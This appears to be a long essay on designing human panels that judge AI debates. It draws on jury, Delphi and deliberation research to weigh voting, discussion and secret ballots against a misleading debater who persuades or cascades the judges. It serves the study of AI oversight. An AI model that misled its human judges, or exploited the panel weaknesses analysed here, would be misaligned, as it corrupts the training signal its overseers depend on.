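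On a question of values, "correct" could mean the side a member would favour after careful reflection. It could also mean the side most of the public would favour after reading the debate, in which case p is the share of the public on that side and the panel is a small opinion poll. Members drawn by lot who vote alone nearly meet the independence condition for such a poll. But the poll measures what people think after reading this particular transcript, so any tricks in it can affect the result.

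### An argument that fools everyone at once

Panel members who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake, because they have all read the same text. Sharing every message with the whole panel limits a persuader who messages members privately, but it doesn't help when everyone already reads the same transcript. Suppose four in five debates are fair, and each reader picks the right side in 70% of those. In the rest, the misleading debater has found an argument that fools most people, and each reader is right only 20% of the time. Each reader is then right 60% of the time overall.

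| Members voting alone | Each right 60% of the time, errors independent | Each right 40% of the time, errors independent | Each right 60% on average, with a shared trap in one debate out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 72% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 79% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

If voters' errors are independent, a panel of 101 is almost always right. With the trap, it is right 80% of the time, and adding more voters won't improve that. A panel of five is about as accurate on average with the trap as without it, but it gets 84% of the fair debates right and only 6% of those containing the trap.

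If training made debaters better at finding such arguments, so that traps appeared in half of all debates instead of a fifth, the panel of five would be right only 45% of the time. The biased rewrites in Liu and colleagues' experiment had a modest effect on the verdicts of people judging alone, so some arguments of this kind already exist.

AI judges provide an extreme case of shared error. Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of one model and told each copy to start from either a true or a false belief about the topic. Majority votes were right 54% of the time with three copies and 56% with seven, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had fixed which belief most copies started with, and the vote largely reproduced it. Human panels are more varied than this, but five people who read the same persuasive page still vary less than five people with separate sources.

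### The objection that stays with one member

Independent voting also stops good arguments from spreading. Suppose the debater arguing for "younger first" claims that younger patients do twice as well on the treatment. Dev notices that the comparison leaves out older patients who started treatment early, so he votes against the policy. The other four miss this and vote in favour, and the policy passes 4–1. If Dev had told the others, any of them could have checked the transcript.

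As a hypothetical example, suppose each member of a five-person panel has a 30% chance of spotting the flaw, and anyone who misses it votes for the misleading side. If members vote without talking, the panel gets the question right only when at least three spot the flaw, which happens 16% of the time. At least one member spots it 83% of the time, so discussion would raise the panel's success rate to 83% if whoever spotted the flaw could always convince the others. If a minority of one or two could convince the others only half the time, the success rate would still be 50%.

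The jury evidence suggests that even the lower figure may be too high, since a lone juror won over a jury of six in fewer than 2% of cases. But many of those jurors probably had only a different impression of the evidence, while Dev has found something the others can check in a minute. The example also assumes that nobody talks Dev out of his objection. Ines might reply that the early starters on her ward did badly too, and Dev, who has never worked in a hospital, might drop the objection even though it is sound.

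### Does talking make judgements better?

Warnings about social influence usually come from experiments on estimation. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money for good estimates. Between rounds, some saw the group's average, some saw all twelve estimates, and some saw neither.

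When the students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true value tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. An outsider would have seen close, confident agreement, but would have had less reason to trust it than before.

People can converge on an answer without making the group's average more accurate. For example, if three people guess 6, 10 and 17 when the truth is 10, their average is 11, which is off by 1. If all three then move to 11, the two who were wrong are much closer to the truth, but the average is still off by 1, and no one can see the disagreement that might have made them doubt it. This follows from a general rule, used by Lorenz and colleagues, that the squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its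 members minus the variance of their answers.

Later researchers disputed how far the warning extends. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the result surprising, because Rowe, Wright and McColl had found in 2005 that feedback improved accuracy, whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model that reproduces the results of an earlier experiment, and concludes that whether influence helps or harms depends on how varied and how accurate the group is at the start. If most people begin with the same bias, learning each other's answers pulls the rest towards it, as *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains, and the group then treats its agreement as evidence.

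Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, and found that the effect of influence depends jointly on how centralised the influence is and how the first estimates are distributed. A panel on which everyone looks to Ines is highly centralised, so results from groups of equals may not apply to it.

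More importantly, Lorenz and colleagues' students never talked. They saw numbers without reasons, which is closer to a show of hands than to a discussion. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people talk in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. At a live event, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer, and afterwards everyone answered all eight again alone.

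The revised answers had 31% less error than the originals. Answering a second time doesn't explain the improvement, because the error of the crowd's average fell by less than 3% on the four questions that nobody had discussed. It is more likely that the answers improved because people gave each other reasons. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory and asked how the groups had reached agreement, "we shared arguments and reasoned together" scored 7.7 out of 10. Following whoever sounded most confident came next, at between 6 and 7, and following the most stubborn person scored 2 or 3.

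Those ratings deserve some suspicion, because people may prefer to remember themselves as reasoning rather than deferring. As a separate check, the researchers calculated what the groups would have answered under several simple rules, including rules that gave extra weight to the most confident members or to those who resisted changing their minds. The real answers were more accurate than any of these rules predicted, so the groups were probably not simply following one person. However, nobody had tried to win over a member beforehand.

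Discussion barely changed how accurately people judged AI debates. In Carro and colleagues' study, members of small groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. The researchers also used answers that people had given alone to calculate how groups of them would have voted.

| How Carro and colleagues scored the answers | Right before reading the debate | Right after reading it | Right after talking |
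|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who then talked in small groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Majority votes | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |

Majority voting and discussion finished within a third of a percentage point of each other. Voting produced the largest gains, as Carro and colleagues conclude, but mainly because it started so low.

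Condorcet's formula explains most of the difference in gains. Across the two sets of answers that Carro and colleagues drew on, individuals went from about 47% right to about 61%. Independent groups of three with those rates would go from about 46% to 66%, because majority voting moves accuracy further from 50%, whether members start below or above it. The votes are therefore good evidence that the debates helped people, but aren't evidence that voting beats discussion. The comparison is also uneven because it sets group verdicts against individual answers.

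Weighting votes by confidence did slightly better, and there is some reason to expect that. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But on a panel facing a skilled persuader, weighting would give more influence to the members the persuader had made most confident. In the same study, people who questioned a single AI adviser became much more confident but no more accurate. A panel that uses weights should record each member's confidence before any discussion, because the students in Lorenz and colleagues' study grew more confident just from seeing that others agreed with them.

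Requiring a panel to talk until it agrees looks like the worst option, at least for AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of one model, accuracy was 44% when judges had to reach consensus, about ten points lower than with majority voting. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Accuracy fell most, from 93% to 82%, in panels where most judges had started from the true belief, so pressure to agree did not simply help whoever was right.

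Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas. In panels of seven copies without a consensus rule, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 51% to 48%, which chance could explain. Minority judges in the mixed panels were more likely to switch if they started from the false belief than from the true one (28% against 11%), while the reverse was true among the copies. Models following an assigned belief are a poor guide to how people behave, but the result fits the evidence from mixed human groups.

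### When nobody can mark the answer

All of this evidence concerns questions that have a correct answer. Lorenz and colleagues expect people to herd even more on matters of opinion, but they chose factual questions so that they could tell herding from learning, which nobody could do on the hospital question.

*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on what discussion adds to private thought about a contested issue, in this case immigration reform. The participants were 402 constituents of two US senators. Some discussed the policies in moderated online text chats, in groups of two to nine, for 45 minutes to an hour. Others worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, on screens that prevented them from rushing. A control group had access to the material but could skip it.

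| Outcome | Thinking alone (points above control) | Discussing (points above control) |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Satisfaction with the session | 4 | 10 |
| Feeling that one had learned or changed one's mind | 5 | 9 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 3 | 9 |
| Correct answers in a factual quiz | 7 | 4 |

Discussion did better overall than thinking alone, most clearly in how people felt about the experience. People who thought alone scored slightly higher on the quiz, the only objective measure, but the gap could be due to chance. None of the measures shows whether anyone's opinion on immigration became wiser. Feeling that you learned something is weak evidence of that, because Bo would probably report the same feeling if Ines had won him over with a good story despite a bad argument.

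The experiment supports the narrower claim that independent voting leaves panel members less satisfied and less engaged. That is a disadvantage if the members have to find their own verdict acceptable, even if independent voting is safer. It may not matter much for a panel whose only job is to supply a training signal.

Researchers disagree about whether independent voting also sacrifices the thinking that discussion prompts. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that the valuable part of deliberation happens inside people's heads, and that conversation is one way to prompt it. Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore reply that arguing, unlike reflection, forces a person to answer a challenge or change her position. Minozzi and colleagues cite two studies, one of attitudes in a citizens' jury and one of knowledge in online town halls, in which most of the change came while people were preparing,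 before they discussed anything.

Goodin's position is more plausible for an AI debate than for an ordinary meeting. The transcript already contains a challenge and a reply, so a member who reads it alone has seen both sides' arguments. But the transcript can't include what only the members know, such as what Carla learned from nursing a parent through the same treatment.

Agreement within a panel can't settle the matter, even when no other measure is available. In Navajas and colleagues' experiment, discussion brought the members of each group closer together but pushed the groups further apart. The same could happen on any panel that scores first and talks afterwards, as grant reviewers often do. Discussion could bring the scores within each panel closer together while leaving two panels that read the same proposal further apart than they would have been without it.

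Discussion would have a serious defect on a value question like the hospital one if it made the verdict depend more on which five people came. The verdict would then be more a matter of chance, even if all five sincerely agreed.

### Several small panels instead of one

The groups' tendency to move apart can also be useful. If they err in different directions, averaging over groups cancels some of the error, and each group still benefits from talking.

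Navajas and colleagues compared the answers that five-person groups agreed on with the average of individuals' first answers. With one or two groups, the agreed answers were no more accurate than the average of the members' own first answers. With three groups, they were more accurate. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individuals who hadn't yet talked. This experiment therefore gives the least support for using a single panel that confers.

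A yes-or-no verdict works differently from an estimate of height, because a group that guesses too high can offset one that guesses too low, and votes have no such middle. Three panels could each give a verdict and let the majority decide. If a misleading debater turns any one panel with probability q, it turns at least two of the three with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³

Condorcet's formula applies again, with panels in place of voters and being misled in place of being right. If q is 0.3, the debater wins 21.6% of the time, so splitting helps. If q is 0.6, the debater wins 64.8% of the time, so splitting makes things worse. The break-even point is one half, so separate panels protect only against a debater that usually fails to start a cascade.

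The calculation assumes that the panels fail independently, which they may not, since all three read the same transcript. Suppose q is 0.05 in half of all debates and 0.55 in the other half, where the debater has found an unusually persuasive argument. The average q is still 0.3, but the majority of three panels now goes wrong 29% of the time instead of 22%, so almost all the benefit of splitting disappears. Splitting a panel reduces the risk from happening to include one persuadable member like Ines, but it offers little protection against an argument that would persuade most people like her.

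Splitting voters into panels helps the misleading debater even when nobody confers, because a majority of majorities loses information about individual votes. If fifteen people each have a 0.4 probability of siding with that debater and vote in one independent ballot, the debater wins 21% of the time. If they vote in three panels of five without talking, the debater wins 24% of the time. Unless discussion within the panels brings out enough good objections to make up for that difference, fifteen separate votes would be safer and take less effort.

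A variation on Navajas and colleagues' design might keep more of both benefits. When they averaged the private answers people gave after talking, the error was 26% lower on average if each person came from a different group than if they used whole groups. The average of five of those answers, one from each of five groups, was more accurate than the average of everyone's original answers. An AI debate could copy this by having five groups of five discuss the transcript, then counting one randomly chosen member's private vote from each group. Ines could still persuade her whole group, but she could affect only one of the five votes that count. This would require twenty-five readers to produce five votes, and nobody appears to have tried it with a debate.

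If three separate panels read the same debate and split 2–1, the developer also learns that the verdict depended on who was judging. With q at 0.3 and independent panels, such a split would happen 63% of the time. A single panel of fifteen might have reported the majority's verdict unanimously, which would have hidden this dependence.

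## Does a secret ballot help once members have talked?

A panel can talk for as long as it likes and still protect its members' votes by holding a secret ballot afterward. The ballot removes the reason for public compliance, where members go along with the group without agreeing, but it doesn't address private acceptance, where the discussion has changed their minds.

Suppose the five members of the hospital panel have finished talking. Ines and Bo sincerely favour putting younger patients first, and Ana and Dev oppose it. Carla has said she agrees with Ines, but privately she doesn't. A show of hands would pass the policy 3–2, but a secret ballot would defeat it 2–3. If Ines had really convinced Carla, the policy would pass 3–2 either way.

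A secret ballot helps only to the extent that views spread through compliance, where members go along with others without being persuaded. Much of the spread may instead come from members accepting the views they hear. In Druckman, Levendusky and McLain's experiment with partisan news, people's opinions moved a long way after they talked to viewers, even though they reported those opinions privately.

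### Public and private answers

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished two reasons people go along with others. Normative influence is pressure to meet others' expectations. Informational influence means taking what others say as evidence about the facts, and it normally leads to private acceptance, according to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*.

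Deutsch and Gerard adapted Asch's conformity experiment for 101 students in New York. Each student had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after seeing or hearing three other people's answers. On 24 of the 36 judgements, all three gave the same wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, the three were actors and everyone answered aloud. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and lights showed them what they took to be the others' answers.

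| How students answered | Average number of times they made the others' mistake |
|---|---|
| Aloud, face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymously | 5.92 |
| Anonymously, after writing their own answer on a pad that they then wiped | 3.90 |
| Aloud, after writing their own answer on unsigned paper | 1.67 |
| Anonymously, after writing their own answer on unsigned paper | 1.37 |
| Anonymously, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |

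Anonymity alone reduced these mistakes by about a sixth, while writing an answer down first reduced the face-to-face mistakes by about three-quarters. The comparison may slightly understate the effect of anonymity, because many students in the anonymous version didn't realise that nobody could identify their answers. But people who judge such lines alone make hardly any mistakes, so most of the 5.92 mistakes probably came from students who took the others' answers as evidence, an influence that a secret ballot can't remove.

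Offering a group prize had the largest effect. Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the five groups, out of twenty, that made the fewest mistakes. Students competing for the tickets followed the others' wrong answers twice as often as those with no prize to share, and 7 of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the group. Panel members who have to produce a good joint verdict may feel a similar obligation, even if their votes are secret.

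The reason writing helped so much is less clear. Students kept the unsigned paper until the end of a series, and Deutsch and Gerard suspected the students thought somebody might read it. The pad, which students wiped after each answer, helped less. So some of the protection may come from students not wanting to look inconsistent.

This protection was useful because the right answer was easy to see, so students who stuck to their first answer were usually right. On a panel, a misleading debater may have talked a member into her first answer, and writing it down could make her harder to correct. This may be one reason so few people in Carro and colleagues' small groups changed their answers.

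### Before, during or after the discussion

A secret ballot before the discussion protects each member's own reading of the transcript and records where the panel started, but the count should stay sealed until the end. If the chair announces a 4–1 split, the dissenter may take the other four votes as evidence against her view.

Early votes may also leave more people unconvinced. *Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous* (2013), a blog post for trial lawyers, reports that in data Waters and Hans collected, juries that voted early were more likely to have at least one juror who disagreed with the final verdict. The effect was small but significant. The post suggests that jurors split into camps after the vote, and that the losing side feels outvoted instead of persuaded. But juries that vote early may also be in a hurry, which would give dissenters less chance to be heard.

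Secret ballots during the discussion let members change sides without having to admit it. Kerr and MacCoun (1985), in *The effects of jury size and polling method*, tested this with 612 students on mock juries of three, six or twelve, which decided armed robbery cases. Some juries took polls by a show of hands and others by secret written ballot. In close cases, juries of the usual sizes deadlocked less often with secret ballots, even though secrecy also lets a dissenter hold out without facing the others. Elster, in *Publicity and Secrecy in Jury Proceedings*, quotes Kerr and MacCoun's explanation that people who have taken a side in public find it hard to switch without looking irresolute.

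Devine and colleagues describe the result differently, saying that secret ballots reduced deadlocks in close cases on juries of twelve but increased them on juries of six. They add that Kerr and MacCoun judged how close a case was by how long the jury deliberated. That is a rough measure, because juries that can't agree also take longer.

If secrecy makes it easier to switch, it makes it easier for Bo to drop Ines's view as well as to adopt it. Elster points out that this benefit depends on holding several ballots. If the panel votes only once, at the end, nobody has an earlier public vote to stay consistent with.

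Whether polling is open or secret also seems to affect how quickly opinions change. Devine and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by James Davis and others in which opinions on openly polled juries moved slowly at first and then faster, while opinions on privately polled juries moved quickly at first and then settled. Openly polled juries might speed up because people join a side when they can see it growing. If so, secret ballots may slow the later stages of a persuasion cascade. It is uncertain whether a panel should poll itself at regular intervals, because juries that did so deadlocked somewhat less often in one experiment and more often in another.

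A secret ballot after the discussion protects members who disagree but have kept quiet. It can also show that an apparent majority never existed. Elster notes that a juror who thinks her view is unpopular may check how many other hands are up before raising her own. If several like-minded jurors do this, nobody raises a hand.

French jurors deliberate alongside professional judges and then vote in secret. According to interviews that Elster cites, they seldom opposed the judges directly, and those who rebelled did so through their votes. The secret ballot let these jurors vote freely, but the rest of the panel never heard their objections.

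### Voting in turn

Panels often ask each member in turn for a view, which gives the first speakers an advantage. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that early speakers can have this advantage even if nobody feels pressure to agree. In an information cascade, people decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not why. At some point it becomes sensible to copy them and ignore one's own judgement.

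Suppose nine panel members vote in turn between two answers, one of which is right. Each member's own reading of the debate has a two-in-three chance of being right, independently of the others'. Anyone who finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin.

- Ana goes first and votes according to her reading.
- Bo votes the same way if his reading agrees with Ana's vote. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
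- Carla goes third. If Ana and Bo voted the same way, their votes outweigh her own reading, so she copies them whatever she thinks. Her vote then tells the next member nothing, so he copies too, and so does everyone after him. If Ana and Bo split, their votes cancel out and Carla starts again as Ana did.

The first two votes are both right with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2), which is 5/9. They are both wrong with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2), which is 2/9. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts over. Two wrong cascades therefore occur for every five right ones, so the panel settles on the wrong answer 2/7 of the time, or about 29%.

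A single judge would be wrong 33% of the time, so the other eight members hardly help. If all nine vote at the same time, each relying on their own reading, the majority is wrong only about 14% of the time, according to Condorcet's formula.

The order of voting matters even more when a debater has won over a panel member. Suppose the misleading debater is certain to get Ines's vote, and the other eight members don't know this and treat her vote like anyone else's.

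| How the nine members vote | Chance of a wrong verdict, no certain convert | Chance of a wrong verdict, Ines certain to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 14% | 26% |
| In turn, with Ines last | 29% | 29% |
| In turn, with Ines first | 29% | 76% |

These figures assume that members who are torn toss a coin. If they follow their own reading instead, voting in turn goes wrong 21% of the time when no member is certain to be wrong, and 47% when Ines is certain to be wrong and votes first. That is still much worse than voting at once.

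Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tried a similar game with students in 1997. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. Each student privately saw a ball from the chosen urn and then announced a guess about which urn it was. Cascades often formed, and some settled on the wrong urn.

Anderson and Holt paid each student for guessing correctly, whereas a panel member should care whether the panel is right, which gives her a reason not to copy earlier votes. Her vote changes a majority verdict only if the other eight split 4–4. If they all voted on their own readings, those readings cancel out and hers is the best guide. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites a proof by Dekel and Piccione (2000) that one well-known model of strategic jurors makes the same predictions whether jurors vote in turn or all at once. In theory, then, a panel of careful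 strategists could safely vote in turn.

In a 1988 experiment that Devine and colleagues review, Davis and others found that the verdicts of evenly split mock juries varied with voting order. When the jurors who favoured acquittal voted first, 75% of juries eventually acquitted, compared with 61% when those who favoured conviction voted first and 69% when everyone voted at once.

When the poll came before any discussion, a juror who favoured acquittal but voted fourth, after three votes to convict, was five times as likely to change sides as one on a jury that voted all at once. Five minutes of talk removed this effect for these jurors, but those who favoured conviction became even more likely to give way.

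A year later, Davis and colleagues studied juries of six with a 4–2 majority. When the two minority members voted first, the majority member who voted third was much more likely to switch. Two converts who speak first can therefore look like a majority to the next person, even when most of the panel disagrees with them. Devine and colleagues caution that it isn't yet clear how much polling affects final verdicts, as opposed to individual votes.

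Some courts control the order in which members vote. In Norway, the foreperson votes last, and in Germany, lay judges vote before professional ones and the presiding judge votes last. A debate panel could copy this only if it knew in advance that the others would follow Ines. With written votes, it wouldn't need to know. Seneca describes a family trial where the emperor Augustus asked everyone to write down a verdict so that they wouldn't simply follow his.

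A secret ballot can prevent an information cascade only if it comes before anyone states a position. People in a cascade sincerely believe that the earlier votes are better evidence than their own impression. If the panel states its positions aloud first, members who copied an answer will write that same answer on the ballot.

### What secret votes hide

A member who votes in secret doesn't have to defend her vote. James Fitzjames Stephen, an English judge, warned in 1883 that secret ballots would be "fatal to any real discussion" among jurors. Elster gives a more recent example, the 2006 trial of Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda operative. According to the foreman, a single juror prevented a death sentence, and the others never found out who it was or why. They therefore had no chance to be persuaded by that juror's reason or to argue against it.

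Elster discusses one remedy, in which members sign their written ballots and the votes are then read out with names. Nobody can copy a vote that hasn't been announced, and anyone whose vote contradicts what she said will have to explain herself. He knows of no jury that does this. The remedy would also bring back some compliance, because Carla would know as she wrote her vote that Ines was about to hear it.

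Secret votes are also hard for outsiders to check. In France in 1792, a revolutionary tribunal acquitted a nobleman named Montmorin, and many people suspected bribery. The jurors had voted with white and black balls, so there was no record of how each had voted. Jurors on the next tribunal had to vote aloud, although opponents warned that an angry crowd might punish them for an acquittal.

Under a secret ballot, even an innocent mistake can be impossible to correct. At a trial in Amiens in 1822, one ballot contained a jumble of letters that may have been a misspelt "oui". No juror would admit to writing it, so the foreman counted it as a "no", and that one vote saved the defendant's life.

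Research on expert committees supports both sides. Gilat Levy's 2007 model concerns members who want a reputation for good judgement. When outsiders can't see individual votes, these members are more likely than they would be in public to vote for the outcome the voting rule favours, such as rejecting a reform that needs a supermajority. But Levy found that secrecy can produce better decisions than openness under the right voting rule.

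Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) studied the committee that sets US interest rates, which began publishing transcripts of its meetings in the 1990s. Elster reports that they found publicity discouraged debate.

Levy's result is about revealing votes, while Meade and Stasavage's is about revealing what people said. A panel chosen by lot has less to fear from either kind of publicity than a committee of career economists, because its members have no professional reputation at stake. They may still care what others in the room think of them, so publishing their remarks under their names could make them more guarded.

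### Hiding names and keeping reasons

A panel could keep individual votes secret and still give outsiders something to examine. Elster suggests publishing anonymised minutes of jury deliberations, as some central banks do for their committees. In ancient Rome, jurors from three social classes put their ballots into separate urns, and the court announced each class's total. People could see whether one class had voted very differently from the others without learning how any particular juror had voted.

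After reading the transcript of an AI debate, each panel member could type a verdict and her main reason under a random code, with the count hidden from everyone. The panel would then talk, and each member would type a second verdict and reason under the same code. The published record would give the totals before and after the discussion, the number of people who switched in each direction, and the reasons, without names or codes. The number of switches matters because a panel could split 3–2 both times even if two members had swapped sides.

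Suppose the hospital panel goes from 1–4 to 4–1, and all three new supporters mention patients who gave up the treatment because of side effects. If neither debater wrote about this, the developer knows that something said in the room changed the verdict, and can check whether the claim is true. If the three instead cite different passages of the transcript, one member's story is less likely to have persuaded them. A single swing proves little, because a good argument can also persuade three people at once. But over hundreds of panels, the developer could see whether discussion keeps moving votes towards the side one particular AI system argued for.

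The record would be only as accurate as the reasons people give. Bo may have followed Ines because she is a nurse and then picked a respectable argument from the transcript to write down. Anonymity is also weak on a panel of five. A unanimous vote reveals how everyone voted, and if a typed reason mentions life on the wards, the others will know who wrote it. Pooling the reasons from many panels before publishing them would hide their writers from outsiders, but not from panel members who had heard Ines tell the same story that afternoon.

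## Can facilitation keep one member from carrying the panel?

Even with a secret ballot, Ines can speak first, speak longest and answer every objection herself in the discussion before the vote. Facilitation changes that discussion, and under the strictest procedure the members never talk to each other.

### From taking turns to never meeting

Equal speaking turns are the simplest rule. The moderator gives each of the five members three uninterrupted minutes, in random order. A second round lets members answer each other, and the moderator keeps her own opinion out of it. If Ines would otherwise have talked for half the meeting, she now gets a fifth of it. But Bo and Carla still know she was a nurse and can still defer to her. Announcing verdicts in turn can also start an information cascade, so the first round should be for reasons only.

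A panel can also collect written reasons before anyone speaks. Each member writes down a verdict, her main reason and the passage of the transcript that supports it. The moderator then reads out the reasons without names. Ines can no longer set the agenda by speaking first, and the panel hears objections that members would otherwise have kept to themselves.

In the earlier example of members reluctant to contradict a nurse, the panel heard the rebuttal to a misleading argument only 34% of the time. If nine in ten of the members who remembered it wrote it on a sheet, the panel would hear it 89% of the time. Groups often need this kind of help. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways discussion goes wrong, including that people talk about what everybody already knows and leave out what only they know.

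In the nominal group technique, which Van de Ven and Delbecq developed in the early 1970s, members write their answers alone, discuss them face to face, then separate and write final answers, which the organiser combines. Carro and colleagues' small groups followed nearly the same steps. The private final answer removes most of the reason for public compliance, but the discussion is still open, and Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, warn that it may give too much weight to the most vocal or eloquent members.

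Delphi, which the RAND Corporation designed in the 1950s for expert forecasting, does away with the talk:

1. Each panelist answers a questionnaire alone. In the classical version, an extra round comes first, in which the panelists themselves say which issues matter.
2. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the range that covers the middle half.
3. Panelists whose answers fall outside that range may have to explain themselves, and the facilitator passes on their reasons without names.
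4. Everyone answers again and is free to change.
5. The rounds continue until the answers settle, usually by the third, and the facilitator averages the last set.

The hospital panel could use Delphi by scoring the policy from 0 to 100. Bo would read that many older patients gave up the treatment halfway, but he wouldn't know that a nurse had written this. He would have to judge the claim on its merits, so Ines couldn't act as an informational pivot. The panel would also lose a good reason to believe the claim, because members wouldn't know it came from someone with years on the ward.

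| Procedure | Ines talks first or most | Others defer to her as a nurse | Others go along to avoid friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | Blocks | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Written reasons before talk | Blocks at the start only | Blocks at the start only | Weakens |
| Nominal group technique | Leaves open during the talk | Leaves open | Blocks most of it in the final answer |
| Delphi | Blocks | Blocks, unless her text gives her away | Weakens, since members still see which way most lean |

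None of the four stops a bad argument that convinces each member on its merits.

### Do structured groups judge better?

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments on accuracy. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. In twelve studies they were more accurate than the average of people who never interacted, with two losses and two ties. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods such as the nominal group technique.

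The score of twelve to two is less decisive than it sounds because, according to Rowe and Wright's 2001 chapter, only five of the twelve studies found significant improvements, and two of those five may have used the same data. The other seven gave qualified support, such as a gain that chance could explain.

The five-to-one count favoring Delphi over ordinary discussion is also weaker than it looks. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) cuts it to three to one by leaving out two papers that hadn't measured accuracy on numerical questions. In its own experiment, 227 students in 44 groups estimated the answers to ten factual questions, and the four methods in the title did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two, while the nominal group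 technique added little to a simple average of individual estimates. With only 11 groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Delphi is probably somewhat more accurate than free discussion on factual questions, but a large gain is unlikely.

The feedback a facilitator circulates seems to matter more than the name of the method. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright had people revise their forecasts after seeing the group's averages, other people's reasons, or nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to be improvements. Those who saw averages changed more, but not towards better answers. Rowe and Wright conclude that pressure to conform changes opinions more than information does, but that information leads to better changes.

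They still recommend sending both averages and reasons. A panel worried about a persuasion cascade has a stronger case for sending only the reasons and withholding the count.

Anonymity doesn't remove the pull of a majority. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial social influence in an experiment with a Delphi-like method, even though participants saw only summaries of each other's answers, and even on questions of pure logic. The groups' final accuracy depended heavily on how tricky the question was. That is a bad sign for debate, because a misleading debater tries to make the question tricky.

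### Talking without having to agree

All of those experiments used questions with right answers. The largest body of evidence on facilitated discussion of contested policy comes from Deliberative Polls, a format political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers invite a random sample of the public, pay them to attend, send them balanced briefings and randomly assign them to small groups. Moderators intervene little, and participants question panels of experts between discussions.

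The organisers don't ask the groups to reach a decision, and they discourage people from saying which policy they favour, so the discussion is about what each policy would do and how much that matters. Participants record their opinions in anonymous questionnaires before and after the discussion.

Across 21 of these polls, 5,736 people in 372 groups discussed 139 issues, which gives 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, researchers can measure three things that might go wrong:

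- **Homogenization** is the fall in the spread of opinion within a group, measured by its standard deviation.
- **Polarization** is how far the group's average moves towards the extreme it was already nearer to.
- **Domination** is how far the average moves towards the starting views of the men, the better educated or the better off.

| Measure | How often it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
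| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

If discussion had no tendency either way, each outcome would occur about half the time. Groups became slightly more alike and moved slightly towards the middle, and their privileged members had no special influence. Stubbornness doesn't explain these results, because the average person's opinion on an issue moved by 0.20.

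However, domination by social class differs from domination by one member such as Ines. If each group followed whichever member it respected, some groups would move up the scale and others down, so the averages for polarization and domination could still be near zero. The homogenization figure is more useful here. If everyone else in a group moved halfway towards Ines's position, the spread of opinion would halve. From a moderate starting spread of 0.25, that is a fall of about 0.12, roughly ten times the average fall in the polls.

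So most groups can't have followed one member that closely. But if one group in ten did, and the spread in the others stayed the same on average, the overall fall would be about 0.012, almost exactly what the polls show. The measurements cluster tightly around zero, so cascades of this size look rare, though an average can't rule them out. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) gives another reason for caution, linking opinion change after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, which can rearrange opinions in ways the usual measures of polarization miss.

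Opinions formed in moderated discussion may not last. In 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in moderated groups of 10 to 12 at America in One Room. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 83% to 59%. The views of a control group of 844 hardly changed. A year later, most participants had returned to their old views. That makes it hard to say which opinion was the considered one, and a panel's verdict would train an AI system on the opinion members held right after the discussion.

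### How to tell persuasion from polarization

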